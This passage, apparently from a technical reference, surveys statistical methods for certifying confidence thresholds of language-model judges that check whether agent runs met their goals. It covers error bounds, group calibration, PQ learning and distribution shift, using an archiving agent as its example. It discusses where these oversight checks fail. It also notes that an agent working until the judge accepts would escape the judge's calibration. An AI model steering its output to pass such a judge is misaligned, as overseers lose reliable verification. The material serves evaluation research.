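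Suppose the archiving judge's list starts with a threshold that accepts 600 outcomes. Its bound is 1.96%, so the threshold passes. The next threshold accepts 700 outcomes with 14 errors. Its bound is 3.1%, so the procedure stops. The designer gets 60% coverage from the same data on which SGR certified nothing. But if the list had started with a threshold that accepts the 500 most confident outcomes, which include 5 errors, the bound would have been 2.09%, and the procedure would have stopped before testing the threshold that accepts 600.

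The designer can't move the starting point after seeing this, because the proof requires an order chosen without looking at the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points if δ is split between them. The designer can instead use a separate batch of labelled cases to choose the start. Kotte's comparison also used a fixed sequence, and its first threshold could accept as few as 20 cases. Hoeffding's bound needs at least 150 accepted cases to certify a 10% target there, so some configurations may have failed only because the scan started at too strict a threshold.

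A well-chosen starting point can increase coverage substantially. On 1,102 requests to voice assistants with a 10% target, Basu raised the guaranteed coverage from 73.8% to 94.0% by testing the thresholds in sequence instead of splitting δ across all of them. These figures aren't directly comparable with SGR's, because Basu limits the share of all requests that the system both answers and gets wrong. If a judge decides only one case in ten, a 2% limit on that share allows a fifth of its verdicts to be wrong.

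*Learn then Test* also handles separate targets for false acceptances and false rejections. A pair of thresholds, one for accepting and one for rejecting, passes only if both error rates pass their tests, so the second target doesn't require splitting δ further. Even with a single candidate pair, a designer who wants at most 1% wrong acceptances and 10% wrong rejections needs at least 299 labeled acceptances and 29 labeled rejections, all error-free.

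### A guarantee on the average calibration set

SGR and *Learn then Test* guarantee that the threshold keeps the risk within the target for all but 5% of calibration sets. Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, that the risk is within the target on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this average is over both the calibration data and the new case. If nine calibration sets in ten led to thresholds with a 1% risk and the tenth to one with an 11% risk, at equal coverage, the average risk would be 2%, which would satisfy a 2% target.

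The original version requires a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter, but selective risk can increase. If five of the archiving judge's six errors were among its 300 most confident verdicts, accepting only those 300 would raise the observed risk from 1% to 1.7%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the guarantee can fail by almost any amount when the loss can increase, and suggests replacing each loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold. This doesn't work for selective risk, because a correct verdict lowers the risk only while the judge gives it, and at some stricter threshold the judge abstains instead. Taking the worst value therefore removes the benefit of every correct verdict, and no threshold passes.

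Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, found a better repair. The rule picks the most lenient threshold whose observed risk is within the target, and the guarantee depends on how much that threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. Let K be the largest such move, counted in places in the confidence ranking. Then

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{decided}) \le \alpha+\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

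With 1,000 calibration cases and a 2% target, each place the threshold moves adds about 0.2 percentage points to the correction. If it moves five places on average, the designer has to aim for 1% to guarantee 2%. In an ImageNet test with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, Angelopoulos estimated the necessary correction at 0.6 percentage points. The uncorrected rule's error rate was very slightly above the target and the corrected rule's was slightly below it, while *Learn then Test* answered noticeably fewer images. Angelopoulos made the estimate by resampling the calibration data and leaves a proof for that step to future work.

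The uncorrected rule is the same one that exceeded its target error rate in about half of Zhou and Wang's trials. The results are compatible, because a rule's error rate can be close to the target on average and still exceed it half the time. A guarantee on the average may be useful to a company that calibrates a separate judge for each of a thousand customers. A firm with one shared drive has only one calibration set, so it would probably rather know that its own threshold meets the target.

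An average guarantee also suits an agent that finishes many tasks before anyone looks at them. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that accepts part of a batch of machine-made labels while limiting the expected share of wrong labels among those accepted. It compares the confidence of each new label with that of the known errors in the calibration set. If only 2 of the archiving judge's 120 errors had confidence as high as a new verdict's, that verdict would be a good candidate for acceptance. The method then accepts as many candidates as it can while keeping the estimated share of errors among them within the target. On 500 mathematics problems with a 5% error target, it accepted 95% of a small model's correct answers, compared with 43% for the best competing method.

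### Errors that the average hides

SGR's guarantee covers the error rate across all the verdicts the judge will give on cases from the same source as the calibration set. The δ applies to each calibration separately, so a designer who recalibrates every month at δ = 5% could have up to a 46% chance of setting at least one threshold in a year whose error rate exceeds the target, if each month's sample is independent.

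The guarantee limits the average error rate over accepted outcomes, not the chance that any particular verdict is wrong. Suppose 20 of the archiving judge's 600 accepted outcomes are unsigned projects. The judge is wrong on 5 of these and on 1 of the other 580. Its error rate is 25% on unsigned projects and 0.2% on everything else, but with 6 errors in 600, a single binomial test still certifies an error rate of at most 2%. The designer could also lower the average by adding trivial cases. If a judge is wrong on 10 of 100 difficult outcomes, its error rate is 10%, and adding 400 empty folders that it judges correctly would lower the rate to 2%.

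In Zhou and Wang's tests of real classifiers on AI-generated images, a single threshold set for a 20% target error rate gave error rates of at most 2% on images from two of the generators and 23% to 30% on images from two others.

Making the judge more cautious overall may not help the weak group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets on which models rely on misleading clues, as the network in the tank story did. Abstaining more always raised average accuracy. But when the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs and the misleading clue was gender, it lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group, because the model's mistakes on that group were its most confident answers. On a language task, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from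 65% to 75% for the worst. Abstention did help every group when the researchers first trained the models to be about equally accurate on all of them, which requires knowing the groups during training.

### The price of a guarantee for each group

A designer can instead calibrate a separate threshold for each group and split δ between the groups. If δ is 5% and there are five groups, each gets 1%. Certifying an error rate of at most 2% then takes 228 error-free verdicts per group, or 1,140 in all, compared with 149 for a single threshold. If the judge's error rate is 1%, each group needs roughly 1,000 accepted cases, compared with 600 in total for a single threshold.

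Collecting enough labelled outcomes is hardest for rare groups. Unsigned projects that the judge accepts make up 2% of the archiving outcomes, so a random sample would need about 7,450 labelled outcomes to contain 149 of them. The designer would do better to look for unsigned projects and label those. This is legitimate as long as the search doesn't favour the easy ones and the resulting sample is used only to set that group's threshold.

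Having too few labels lowers coverage. In one of Zhou and Wang's simulations, a single threshold for a 10% target covered 62% of cases. When they calibrated each group separately and applied the strictest resulting threshold to every group, coverage fell to 2%.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests a gentler method. Each group has its own threshold, and a case that fails it can still pass under the threshold of a broader group. On school science questions with a target error rate of 10%, coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models had error rates of about 2%, so much of the coverage was lost to reducing errors further than the target required.

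The experiment is also weak evidence about real groups, because its "easy", "medium" and "hard" groups were just bands of the model's own confidence score. The second chance weakens the guarantee too, since the broader threshold limits only the average error rate across all the leftover cases. An unsigned project that failed its own group's threshold could still pass the broader one.

Salem and colleagues also split δ over the groups, but not over the 100 thresholds they tried for each group, and they took the most lenient threshold that passed. Their ordinary single threshold, chosen the same way, exceeded its target on 11% of data splits for one model, although δ was 5%. The uncorrected search over thresholds is a likelier cause than the one they give, along with chance variation in the test halves. They blame the small calibration set for making the binomial bound loose, but a loose bound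 would cause fewer overruns.

Group guarantees work only for groups that somebody has thought of and that the judge can recognise. A designer who knows that signatures matter can calibrate unsigned projects separately, but could also just tell the agent the rule. Designers can't do either for a requirement they haven't thought of, such as the invoice.

### Representative cases instead of a correct interpretation

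Certifying a threshold by counting errors doesn't require realizability, as the error-free judge does. The judge can be any language model, even one that misreads the instructions or has badly calibrated confidence. If it judges by brightness and the calibration set includes Soviet tanks under cloud, the count will include its errors and the threshold will fail certification.

The proof also holds for contested cases. If the project manager labels some unsigned projects and the account manager labels others, the method counts each label that differs from the judge's verdict as an error and raises the threshold if possible. The certified risk is then the rate at which the judge disagrees with whichever manager labels the case.

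The guarantee requires calibration cases that represent the ones the judge will meet and that played no part in building it. The twenty archived projects are therefore unsuitable. If the designer reads through the calibration errors, rewrites the judge's prompt to fix them and then counts errors again on the same cases, the new count will be too low and the binomial bound no longer applies.

If realizability holds, the error-free judge's verdicts are correct even on outcomes unlike any of the examples. The guarantee for a certified threshold covers only outcomes from the same source as the labeled examples, so the designer has to get new labels when the source changes.

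## What trials of judges with guarantees have found

Since 2024, several research groups have applied certified thresholds to language-model judges. Most of these judges compare or check chatbot answers. In one trial, from September 2026, the judge instead decides whether the outcomes of finished agent runs satisfy the instructions.

### Predicting which answer people prefer

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, asked a judge which of two answers to a question most people would prefer. They set the confidence threshold by fixed-sequence testing, with 500 labelled pairs and a failure probability of 10%.

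The confidence score, called Simulated Annotators, comes from asking the judge to imitate particular people. The prompt shows five past comparisons with one annotator's choices, then a new pair of answers, and the judge predicts which one that annotator would choose. The judge does this for five annotators. The verdict is the answer with the higher average probability, and that average is the confidence, which is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

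When GPT-4-turbo judged chatbot answers, the confidence score based on imitating annotators was higher for a randomly chosen right verdict than for a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time. The figure was 64% for the model's ordinary probability and 55% for a confidence the model stated in words. When coin flips replaced the real annotators' choices, the figure was still 70.5%, so much of the gain on this task seems to come from averaging over different prompts rather than from imitating real people. On summaries of online posts, the coin-flip version was hardly better than the ordinary probability, and using the real choices added two percentage points.

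The judge is a cascade of three models. Each pair goes first to Mistral-7B, the cheapest, which gives a verdict if its confidence is above its threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence isn't above its threshold either, the cascade abstains. The researchers calibrate each model only on the pairs that the earlier models left undecided, and allot each model a third of δ. The cascade's selective risk is a weighted average of the three models' risks, so it meets the target if all three do.

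On a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's comparisons of chatbot answers, the cascade decided 79.1% of pairs and agreed with people on over 80% of those. The two cheaper models gave 88.1% of the verdicts. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade decided 63.2% of pairs. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the guaranteed minimum of 90% (δ = 10%). GPT-4-turbo with a threshold chosen from the observed error alone met the target in only 54% of splits.

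These targets are loose. An 80% agreement target allows a selective risk of 20%, only slightly below GPT-4-turbo's base risk of 22.2% when it decided every pair. At that base risk, the abstention floor for the 15% target is about 8.5%, but the cascade abstained on 36.8% of pairs.

Jung and colleagues also collected three to five new human verdicts on each of 600 pairs to see which kinds of pairs the cascade abstained on. On average, 90.2% of annotators chose the majority answer on the pairs it decided, compared with 81.5% on the pairs it left undecided. The cascade therefore tends to abstain on pairs that people disagree about more, although most of the undecided pairs still had a clear majority.

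The method assumes that agreement with people rises with the judge's confidence. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't always true, even with GPT-4 as the judge. If the thresholds are fixed in advance, a stretch of confident errors reduces coverage but doesn't break the guarantee. To make such stretches less common, Jin and colleagues train a small network to rank verdicts that people agreed with above those they rejected, using the judge's probabilities under many sets of examples.

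### A cheaper signal and a gap in its proof

Judges that compare answers often favour whichever answer comes first. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) therefore asks the judge twice, swapping the order, and averages the probabilities. A judge that picks the first answer both times with 90% confidence averages 50% for each answer, and abstains. This method takes two calls instead of five, and in their tests it ranked errors better than Simulated Annotators. Confidence stated in words by a 7-billion-parameter judge was no better than chance.

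With a 10% target, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong, averaged over 1,000 random splits. But the theorem behind this result is too strong. The calibration rule adds 0.1 points for each correct verdict above the threshold and subtracts 0.9 for each error. It then picks the most lenient threshold with a total of at least 1 point, so a threshold can qualify with only ten correct verdicts and no errors.

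Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of cases at every level of confidence. There is about a 28% chance that its ten most confident calibration verdicts will all be right, in which case the rule will set a threshold. Whatever the threshold, 12% of the accepted verdicts will be wrong, although the theorem's limit is 10% for any judge. Angelopoulos's correction for losses that can rise at stricter thresholds addresses this kind of failure. The experiments presumably came out well because their judges' scores did help predict errors.

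### Searching for evidence before abstaining

A judge that is unsure can sometimes look for more evidence before it gives up. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested this on factual questions, where the judge marks a single answer as correct or incorrect without seeing the right one. It first gives a verdict v₁ from memory, with uncertainty U₁. If U₁ is too high, it searches the web, reads the top three results and gives a second verdict v₂ with uncertainty U₂:

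$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}v_1 & \text{if } U_1\le t_1,\\ v_2 & \text{if } U_1>t_1 \text{ and } U_2\le t_2,\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The designer chooses the pair of thresholds, t₁ and t₂, that lets the judge decide the most calibration cases while keeping the binomial bound within the target.

The researchers tried targets from 5% to 25% with four judges, two answering models and four sets of 2,000 questions. The error rate, averaged over 100 splits, was at or below the target in all 32 combinations. But with δ set to 5%, the guarantee is that 95% of calibrations succeed, which an average can't confirm. The average was often only one or two percentage points below the target, with a standard deviation of about the same size, so some splits probably exceeded the target.

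The table gives coverage at a 20% target when the model Qwen3-8B judged answers that Qwen3-8B had written.

| Question set | From memory only | With search | With search, corrected for trying many thresholds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

Searching helps because it lowers the base risk. On Natural Questions, the judge was right 54% of the time from memory and 79% with search results, which cuts the abstention floor from about 33% to about 1%. But on HotpotQA, much of the improvement came from the wording of the search prompt. Coverage was still 57% when the researchers gave the judge that prompt with no results in it, compared with 7% when they only asked it to check its first verdict.

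The last column matters most to a designer who wants a proof. The main results don't correct for the number of threshold pairs the search tries, which can reach a million with 1,000 calibration questions. Badshah and colleagues also report a version that splits δ over all the pairs. At a 10% target, its coverage was 1% on TriviaQA and zero on the other three sets. They call this correction very loose, since neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases. Fixed-sequence testing over a short list of threshold pairs could avoid most of this loss of coverage.

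Coverage also depended on how the researchers labelled the answers. In the main results, a language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. At a 15% target on Natural Questions, a larger judge, Qwen3-14B, covered 56% of cases with these labels, but none when the labels required a word-for-word match.

The archiving agent could use the same rule by searching the client's emails when a folder contains no sign-off. That would settle some of these cases, but it wouldn't show whether the user requires a sign-off at all, unless she has written that down somewhere.

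### Setting thresholds for several judges at once

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel of three models that voted on which of two replies was better. Each model abstained if its score was too close to even, and the panel gave a verdict only if at least two models chose the same reply.

Models spread their scores differently. A threshold of 0.05 might suit one model and 0.20 another, so using one threshold for all three models on a panel can make one of them abstain nearly always. The method first finds the threshold at which each model would meet the target alone. It then multiplies all three thresholds by the smallest common factor at which the panel's own verdicts meet the target. Panels that skipped this second step missed the 10% target, with risks of 11.8% to 15.4%.

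The method was tested on 1,800 pairs of replies from three kinds of dialogue. On long-running social chats, the panel decided 46.2% of pairs and a single judge decided 34.6%. Three differently prompted copies of the strongest model decided 49.5% with an ordinary vote, so using different models didn't help on these chats.

The 10% target, like Basu's, limits wrong verdicts as a share of all pairs, so at 46.2% coverage it allows up to 21.6% of the verdicts given to be wrong. For the three copies, 19.6% of the verdicts given were wrong, compared with a base risk of 26.8%. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. The method sets the ratios between thresholds on the same pairs it uses for the final calibration, but its proof strictly requires a separate batch for setting the ratios.

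Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs access to the models' internal probabilities, assigns no penalty to abstaining, and can fail when the cases change. They leave the design of the human review to others.

### Judging finished agent runs

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge closest to the kind this reference is about. The judge reads the record of an agent's run and estimates the probability that the agent completed its task. It rejects runs below one threshold, accepts runs above another and leaves the rest to a person. The paper certifies each threshold separately, with a δ of 5%.

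At a 10% target, a trained 4-billion-parameter judge could reject 58.5% of runs on live websites and 29.7% of runs in customer-service dialogues where the agent used tools. At six minutes per review, this would save about 59 hours per thousand website runs and 30 hours per thousand customer-service runs. The customer-service figure is less reliable, because the same procedure certified only 15% coverage on a separate calibration set of tool-use runs.

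At a 10% target, no judge could accept any runs from any of the seven collections. At 20%, only some tool-use runs could be accepted, with 27% coverage. The guarantee therefore helps a company that wants to discard failed runs, but not a user who wants to rely on a verdict that the task is done.

Certified rejection is also easiest when agents fail often. Only 26% of the website runs had succeeded, so a judge that rejected every run unread would have been wrong on 26%. Gan and colleagues found that coverage for rejection closely followed

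$$\text{coverage} \approx 1.08\,(1-\pi)(2A-1)-0.05,$$

where π is the agent's success rate and A is the chance that the judge, before training, scores a successful run above a failed one. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and A is 0.9, this gives about 4%. That is an extrapolation, since the formula fits seven collections with success rates between 16% and 48%.

Agent runs also violate the binomial bound's assumption of independence, because test collections contain many attempts at each task, and these tend to succeed or fail together. In one collection, 512 runs of simple web tasks carried about as much information as 39 independent ones. With a target error rate of 20%, the ordinary bound certified 98% coverage on that collection. When the researchers redrew the tasks at random, the error rate exceeded the target in 17.5% of draws.

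The replacement method repeatedly resamples whole tasks, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the error rate each time. A threshold passes if almost all of the recalculated rates are within the target. In simulations with 20 to 500 tasks, the method exceeded the target at most 1% of the time, though the ordinary bound also held in nearly all of them. Methods with an exact proof for grouped data certified nothing on the real collections.

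Redrawing can certify a threshold on too little evidence when errors are rare. If the judge made no errors on the runs above a threshold, no redraw can contain one, so the threshold passes no matter how few runs there are. On a collection of 21 code repairs, the method certified a threshold from 13 runs, while the binomial bound needs at least 29 error-free verdicts for a 10% target. The researchers set that result aside because it came from only seven tasks. They checked the thresholds for the two main collections on new tasks, where 1% to 4% of rejections were wrong.

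Larger models were not reliably better judges. Certified coverage on the website runs was 70.4% with GPT 5.6 Sol and 49.7% with Claude Sonnet 5, but neither model had any on the tool-use runs. Results also depended on how the researchers obtained the confidence. When Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned first and then stated a probability, it ranked successful website runs above failed ones about 90% of the time. Using the share of ten quick one-word verdicts instead lowered this to 69% and gave no certified coverage. In the older preference trials, by contrast, stated confidence was nearly useless.

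On a large set of code repairs, no judge certified anything. Hidden tests decided whether each repair had succeeded, but the judges read only the record of the agent's run, which didn't include those tests.

*Conf-Gen* (2026) guarantees that at least one of an agent's several attempts at a web task succeeds, but it doesn't certify a judgment of which one did, so the user still has to find it. The agent succeeded on nearly 60% of single attempts, and the method guaranteed a success rate over 65% with fewer than two attempts on average. But the success labels came from a language model.

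*CASEL* (2026) certifies individual actions, weighting each error by its consequences. It takes one random step from each of 40,000 calibration runs so that the steps are independent. With a limit of 1.5% on the weighted risk, the agent could carry out 69.1% of actions directly, at a true risk of 0.48%. With limits below 1.4%, certification failed even with that much data because of the margin that Hoeffding's inequality adds.

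*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) sets its threshold on whole runs. It proves that a score based only on the final answer can't control errors made earlier in the run, such as the archiving agent's failure to ask the account manager first.

### What carries over to goal judgments

The statistical method also works for agents that judge outcomes, because it counts errors regardless of what the verdict is about. The coverage figures are much harder to transfer.

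In a preference trial, the judge compares two answers and can correctly pick the better one even if both are bad. A goal judgment concerns a single outcome, and this difference affects how reliably a model can judge its own work. When Cheng and colleagues let models judge pairs that included their own replies, accuracy changed by less than three percentage points. When they scored each reply separately, using the probability the judging model assigned to the reply's text, self-judging lowered accuracy on emotional-support dialogues from 83% to 64%. Text probability is a cruder score than a verdict, but the drop is a reason not to assume that the small effect for pairs applies to single outcomes.

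Several preference trials also left out borderline cases. *SCOPE* and the dialogue panel excluded pairs that people called a tie. When Jung and colleagues used a dataset that kept ties, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with people fell to 63.2%, and the cascade covered 42.6% of pairs at a target of 80% agreement. For goal judgments, borderline cases are the ones the designer most wants the judge to handle well.

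Judging factual answers is more like judging whether a goal was met, because both require a yes-or-no verdict on one item. But the right verdict on an unsigned project depends on what the particular user meant, whereas a factual question usually has a reference answer that anyone can look up.

A judge and a labeller can also agree because they make the same mistake. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) avoids this by having a model predict which version of a product won a randomised experiment, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A user's verdict on an archived folder protects less against shared mistakes. If the folder looks tidy and both she and the judge overlook an open task, calibration counts the judge's error as a correct verdict.

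Finally, the chatbots in these trials wrote their answers without any contact with the judge. An agent submits its outcome to the judge only after deciding that it's finished, and by then it may have fixed the failures that are easy to see. Gan and colleagues' runs include this effect, which may be one reason why accepting runs was so much harder than rejecting them. But their agents got no feedback from the judge, and an agent that keeps working until the judge accepts would produce different outcomes from the ones used for calibration.

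## What happens to errors and coverage when the cases change

Suppose some folders on the shared drive belong to two teams. When the designer calibrates the archiving judge, these shared folders make up 5% of cases. The judge is wrong on 10.5% of them and on 0.5% of ordinary folders, and its confidence always meets the threshold, so it never abstains. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%, which just meets a 1% target. Then two departments merge, and half of all folders become shared. The error rate rises to 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 10.5% = 5.5%, although the judge still uses the same threshold and decides every folder.

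A judge that abstains wherever its surviving interpretations disagree can lose coverage without making more errors. Suppose the user labelled twenty folders, none of them shared. Her labels fit both "archive when either team has finished" and "archive when both have". If every shared folder has one team finished and the other still working, this judge refers all of them to the user. The share of folders it decides falls from 95% before the merger to 50% after it, but it still makes no errors. The threshold judge's errors rise from 10 to 55 per 1,000 folders.

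The user can end those referrals by answering one of them, because her answer leaves only one interpretation. The threshold judge gives its wrong verdicts with the same high confidence as before, so nobody has a reason to check or correct them.

Both calculations assume covariate shift, meaning the mix of cases changes but the correct verdict on each case doesn't. If the user starts requiring a paid invoice as well, the assumption fails, and both judges will keep applying her old rule.

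Setting a separate threshold for each group gives some protection against a change in the mix of cases. If the judge's error rate is at most 1% on ordinary folders and at most 1% on shared ones, it's at most 1% on any mix of the two. But a judge that is wrong on 10.5% of shared folders may have no threshold that passes for them, in which case it has to abstain on all of them, like the disagreement judge. In Salem and colleagues' tests, a single threshold exceeded its risk limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of question groups changed. In their main test on school science questions, group thresholds never exceeded the limit in 500 trials for the two better models, but on a harder benchmark one of those models abstained on everything.

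### Using unlabelled cases to decide where to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proposed a compromise called PQ learning. P is the distribution that the labelled examples come from, and Q is the distribution of cases the judge meets in use, which may differ from P in any way. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled cases from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, its judge must satisfy

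$$\Pr_P(\text{judge abstains})+\Pr_Q(\text{judge decides and is wrong})\le\varepsilon .$$

The error term counts wrong verdicts as a share of all new cases, so selective risk can be higher.

The example of the user who archives projects whose idle times fall within a hidden window shows why the learner needs unlabelled cases from Q. If she has labelled 99 projects, all "keep", the error-free judge decides nothing, because the window could lie in any gap between their idle times. A judge that always answered "keep" would usually be right if new projects resembled the old ones, since few of them would fall in any one gap. But if 30% of the new projects had idle times in the same gap, it could be wrong on all of that 30%. No rule fixed beforehand can identify that gap, but the learner can find it from the new projects' idle times, even without any verdicts.

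Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It picks an interpretation h that fits all the labelled examples. Every verdict the judge gives will come from h.
2. It runs h on the unlabelled new cases and starts by deciding all of them.
3. It searches for a rival interpretation that also fits all the labelled examples but contradicts h on as many of the still-decided new cases as possible.
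4. If the rival contradicts h on more than a share ε of the new cases, the judge abstains wherever the two disagree, and the search starts again.
5. If no rival does, the algorithm stops.

In the example with twenty labelled folders, suppose ε is 10%. Before the merger, the two readings of "finished" disagree on only 5% of new folders, so Rejectron decides every folder and may be wrong on that 5%. After the merger, the readings disagree on 50% of new folders, and Rejectron abstains on every shared folder. The error-free judge would have abstained on shared folders however often they appeared.

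Under realizability, errors stay below ε once the algorithm stops. The correct interpretation fits all the labelled examples, so it's one of the possible rivals. If the judge's wrong verdicts made up more than a share ε of all the new cases, the correct interpretation would contradict h on those cases, and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped.

Abstention on cases from P stays low for a different reason. Each round removes more than a share ε of the new cases, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. No rival contradicts h on a labelled example, so the judge would decide every labelled example. When a rule is built from so few interpretations and covers every example in a large random sample, it will probably cover nearly all other cases from P too. In the folder example, a few hundred random labels would almost certainly include some shared folders. The user's verdicts on those folders would eliminate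 the wrong reading, so the judge could decide the remaining cases.

For n labelled and n unlabelled cases and a class with VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{errors on }Q\le 2\varepsilon^*,\quad \text{abstentions on }P\le\varepsilon^*,\qquad \varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For windows, d is 2. With 10,000 cases of each kind and δ = 5%, the bound allows errors on up to 26% of new cases and abstention on up to 13% of old ones. With a million of each, these limits fall to about 3% and 1.5%. Some of this looseness is unavoidable, because for some classes no learner's combined errors and abstentions can shrink faster than √(d/n). Without a shift, errors alone shrink roughly like d/n.

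Noise makes the guarantee much weaker. If the best interpretation is wrong on a share η of both old and new cases, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on new cases and its abstention rate on old ones are both below √(η/8). For example, if contested folders make the best interpretation wrong on 2% of cases, that limit is 5%.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

PQ learning doesn't limit abstention on the new cases, and no method could do so for every shift. If all the new folders were of a kind missing from the examples, the judge would have no information about the correct verdicts and would have to abstain on all of them. But the loss of coverage is limited when the new cases overlap with the old. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

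$$\Pr_Q(\text{judge abstains})\le\Pr_P(\text{judge abstains})+|P-Q|_{TV}.$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the smallest share of old cases you would have to replace to get the new mix. It's 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the folder example it's 45%, because 45 of every 100 folders have to change from ordinary to shared. The bound is then 5% + 45% = 50%, which equals the share of folders on which the disagreement judge abstains.

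The bound is often loose. If shared folders disappeared instead, the distance would be 5% and the bound would allow 10% abstention, even though the judge would decide every case. A more informative bound uses how much more common each kind of case has become. Cases that are at most Λ times as common as before contribute at most Λ times the old abstention rate to the new rate. If no kind of case has become more than ten times as common, a judge that abstained on 0.1% of old cases can abstain on at most 1% of new ones.

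In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case handwritten letters and tested them on a mixture in which half the letters were capitals. The simplest version of their method trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones and abstains where a case looks new. It kept errors low while abstaining mostly on capitals. But SelectiveNet, an existing selective classifier that was trained without the new letters, also did well, with an error rate of 0.8% while abstaining on 46% of the mixture. SelectiveNet failed when the researchers filled half the test set with near-copies of letters that a classifier had got wrong.

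### What later algorithms made computable

The search for a rival takes the most computation. Rejectron can run it using any program that finds the interpretation with the fewest errors on a labelled dataset, but for many classes no fast program like this is known. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work on the problem. In 2021, Kalai and Kanade showed that PQ learning with an arbitrary P is equivalent to another learning problem, which is already hard for simple rules such as "archive a project if it has all of these properties". An efficient algorithm for those rules would also solve a problem that most researchers believe is intractable.

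Later algorithms avoid this by assuming that P has a known, simple form. Goel and colleagues gave the first efficient ones in 2024, for cases such as normally distributed features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended them to rules that list several alternative combinations of properties. With s combinations and d properties, the running time fell from roughly d to the power √s to roughly d to the power (log s)². Their algorithm looks for patterns that are much more common among new cases than among old cases to which h gives the same verdict, and abstains on cases that match them. This result assumes that each property is present in half of the examples, independently of the others, which clearly isn't true of closed tasks and client signatures.

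Klivans and colleagues introduced testable learning with distribution shift, which requires less than PQ learning. The learner either rejects the whole batch of new cases or gives a judge that decides all of them. After the merger, it might reject the whole batch, leaving even the ordinary folders unjudged. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that this is no easier than PQ learning when P is arbitrary, so giving up judgments on the ordinary folders doesn't avoid the computational problem. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention under shift to agents that can stop partway through a task.

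These algorithms are useful mainly for showing which guarantees are possible. A language model that judges outcomes isn't in any of the classes they cover, so a designer has to rely on measured results.

### Fixed and adaptive thresholds on new data

Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for example calibrating on trivia questions and testing on questions people had typed into a search engine. With a 10% target, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

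Adaptive conformal inference is a common remedy. The system learns whether each answer it gave was right, and makes the threshold stricter after errors and slightly more lenient otherwise. Kotte tried seven step sizes, and with each one, errors still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. The update formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would loosen the threshold after errors. This is probably a misprint, since Kotte reports that the method helped under milder shifts, but the result should be treated with some caution.

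*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested several methods on 16 sets of medical and mathematics questions, arranged in deliberately unfavourable orders. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the risk limit in 15 sets, and a fixed threshold exceeded it in 14. *Learn then Test* exceeded it in four sets and answered no questions in ten. The paper's own method never exceeded the limit, but it answered no questions in nine sets.

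Adaptive thresholds usually limit wrong answers as a share of all cases, so they can stay within that limit while selective risk, the share of answered cases that are wrong, is far above it. Kotte's transfers were also unusually hard. The models' base risk, their error rate when they answer every case, was between 40% and 84% on the new datasets, so any method would have had to abstain on at least a third of cases to bring selective risk down to 10%.

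The adaptive threshold did much better under gentler shifts. When Kotte split datasets by the order of their items, which partly follows publication date, the fixed threshold exceeded the target in 15 of 25 configurations and the adaptive threshold in 1. When difficult examples became up to three times as common, the fixed threshold went from failing in 8% of configurations to failing in 56%, while the adaptive threshold failed in fewer than 12%. The folder example is closer to this second test than to a change of dataset.

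Kotte also tested a monitor that learns the correct answer to every case, including those it abstained on. It keeps a running bet for each threshold, like the hypothetical gambler used for calibration, and answers only when the accumulated evidence supports the target. It did not exceed the target in any of the 16 transfers. On other data, where the target was achievable, it answered between 65% and 97% of cases.

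The extra feedback is essential, because Kotte proves that any method that sometimes answers, and learns only whether its own answers were right, will break an anytime guarantee on some sequence of cases. Such a method has to judge some folders of a new kind to find out whether that kind is safe to judge. An agent that defers has the opposite gap in its feedback, since the user gives verdicts on the folders it refers to her but nobody checks the ones it decided. A monitor like Kotte's would need someone to check those too, which removes most of the benefit of having a judge.

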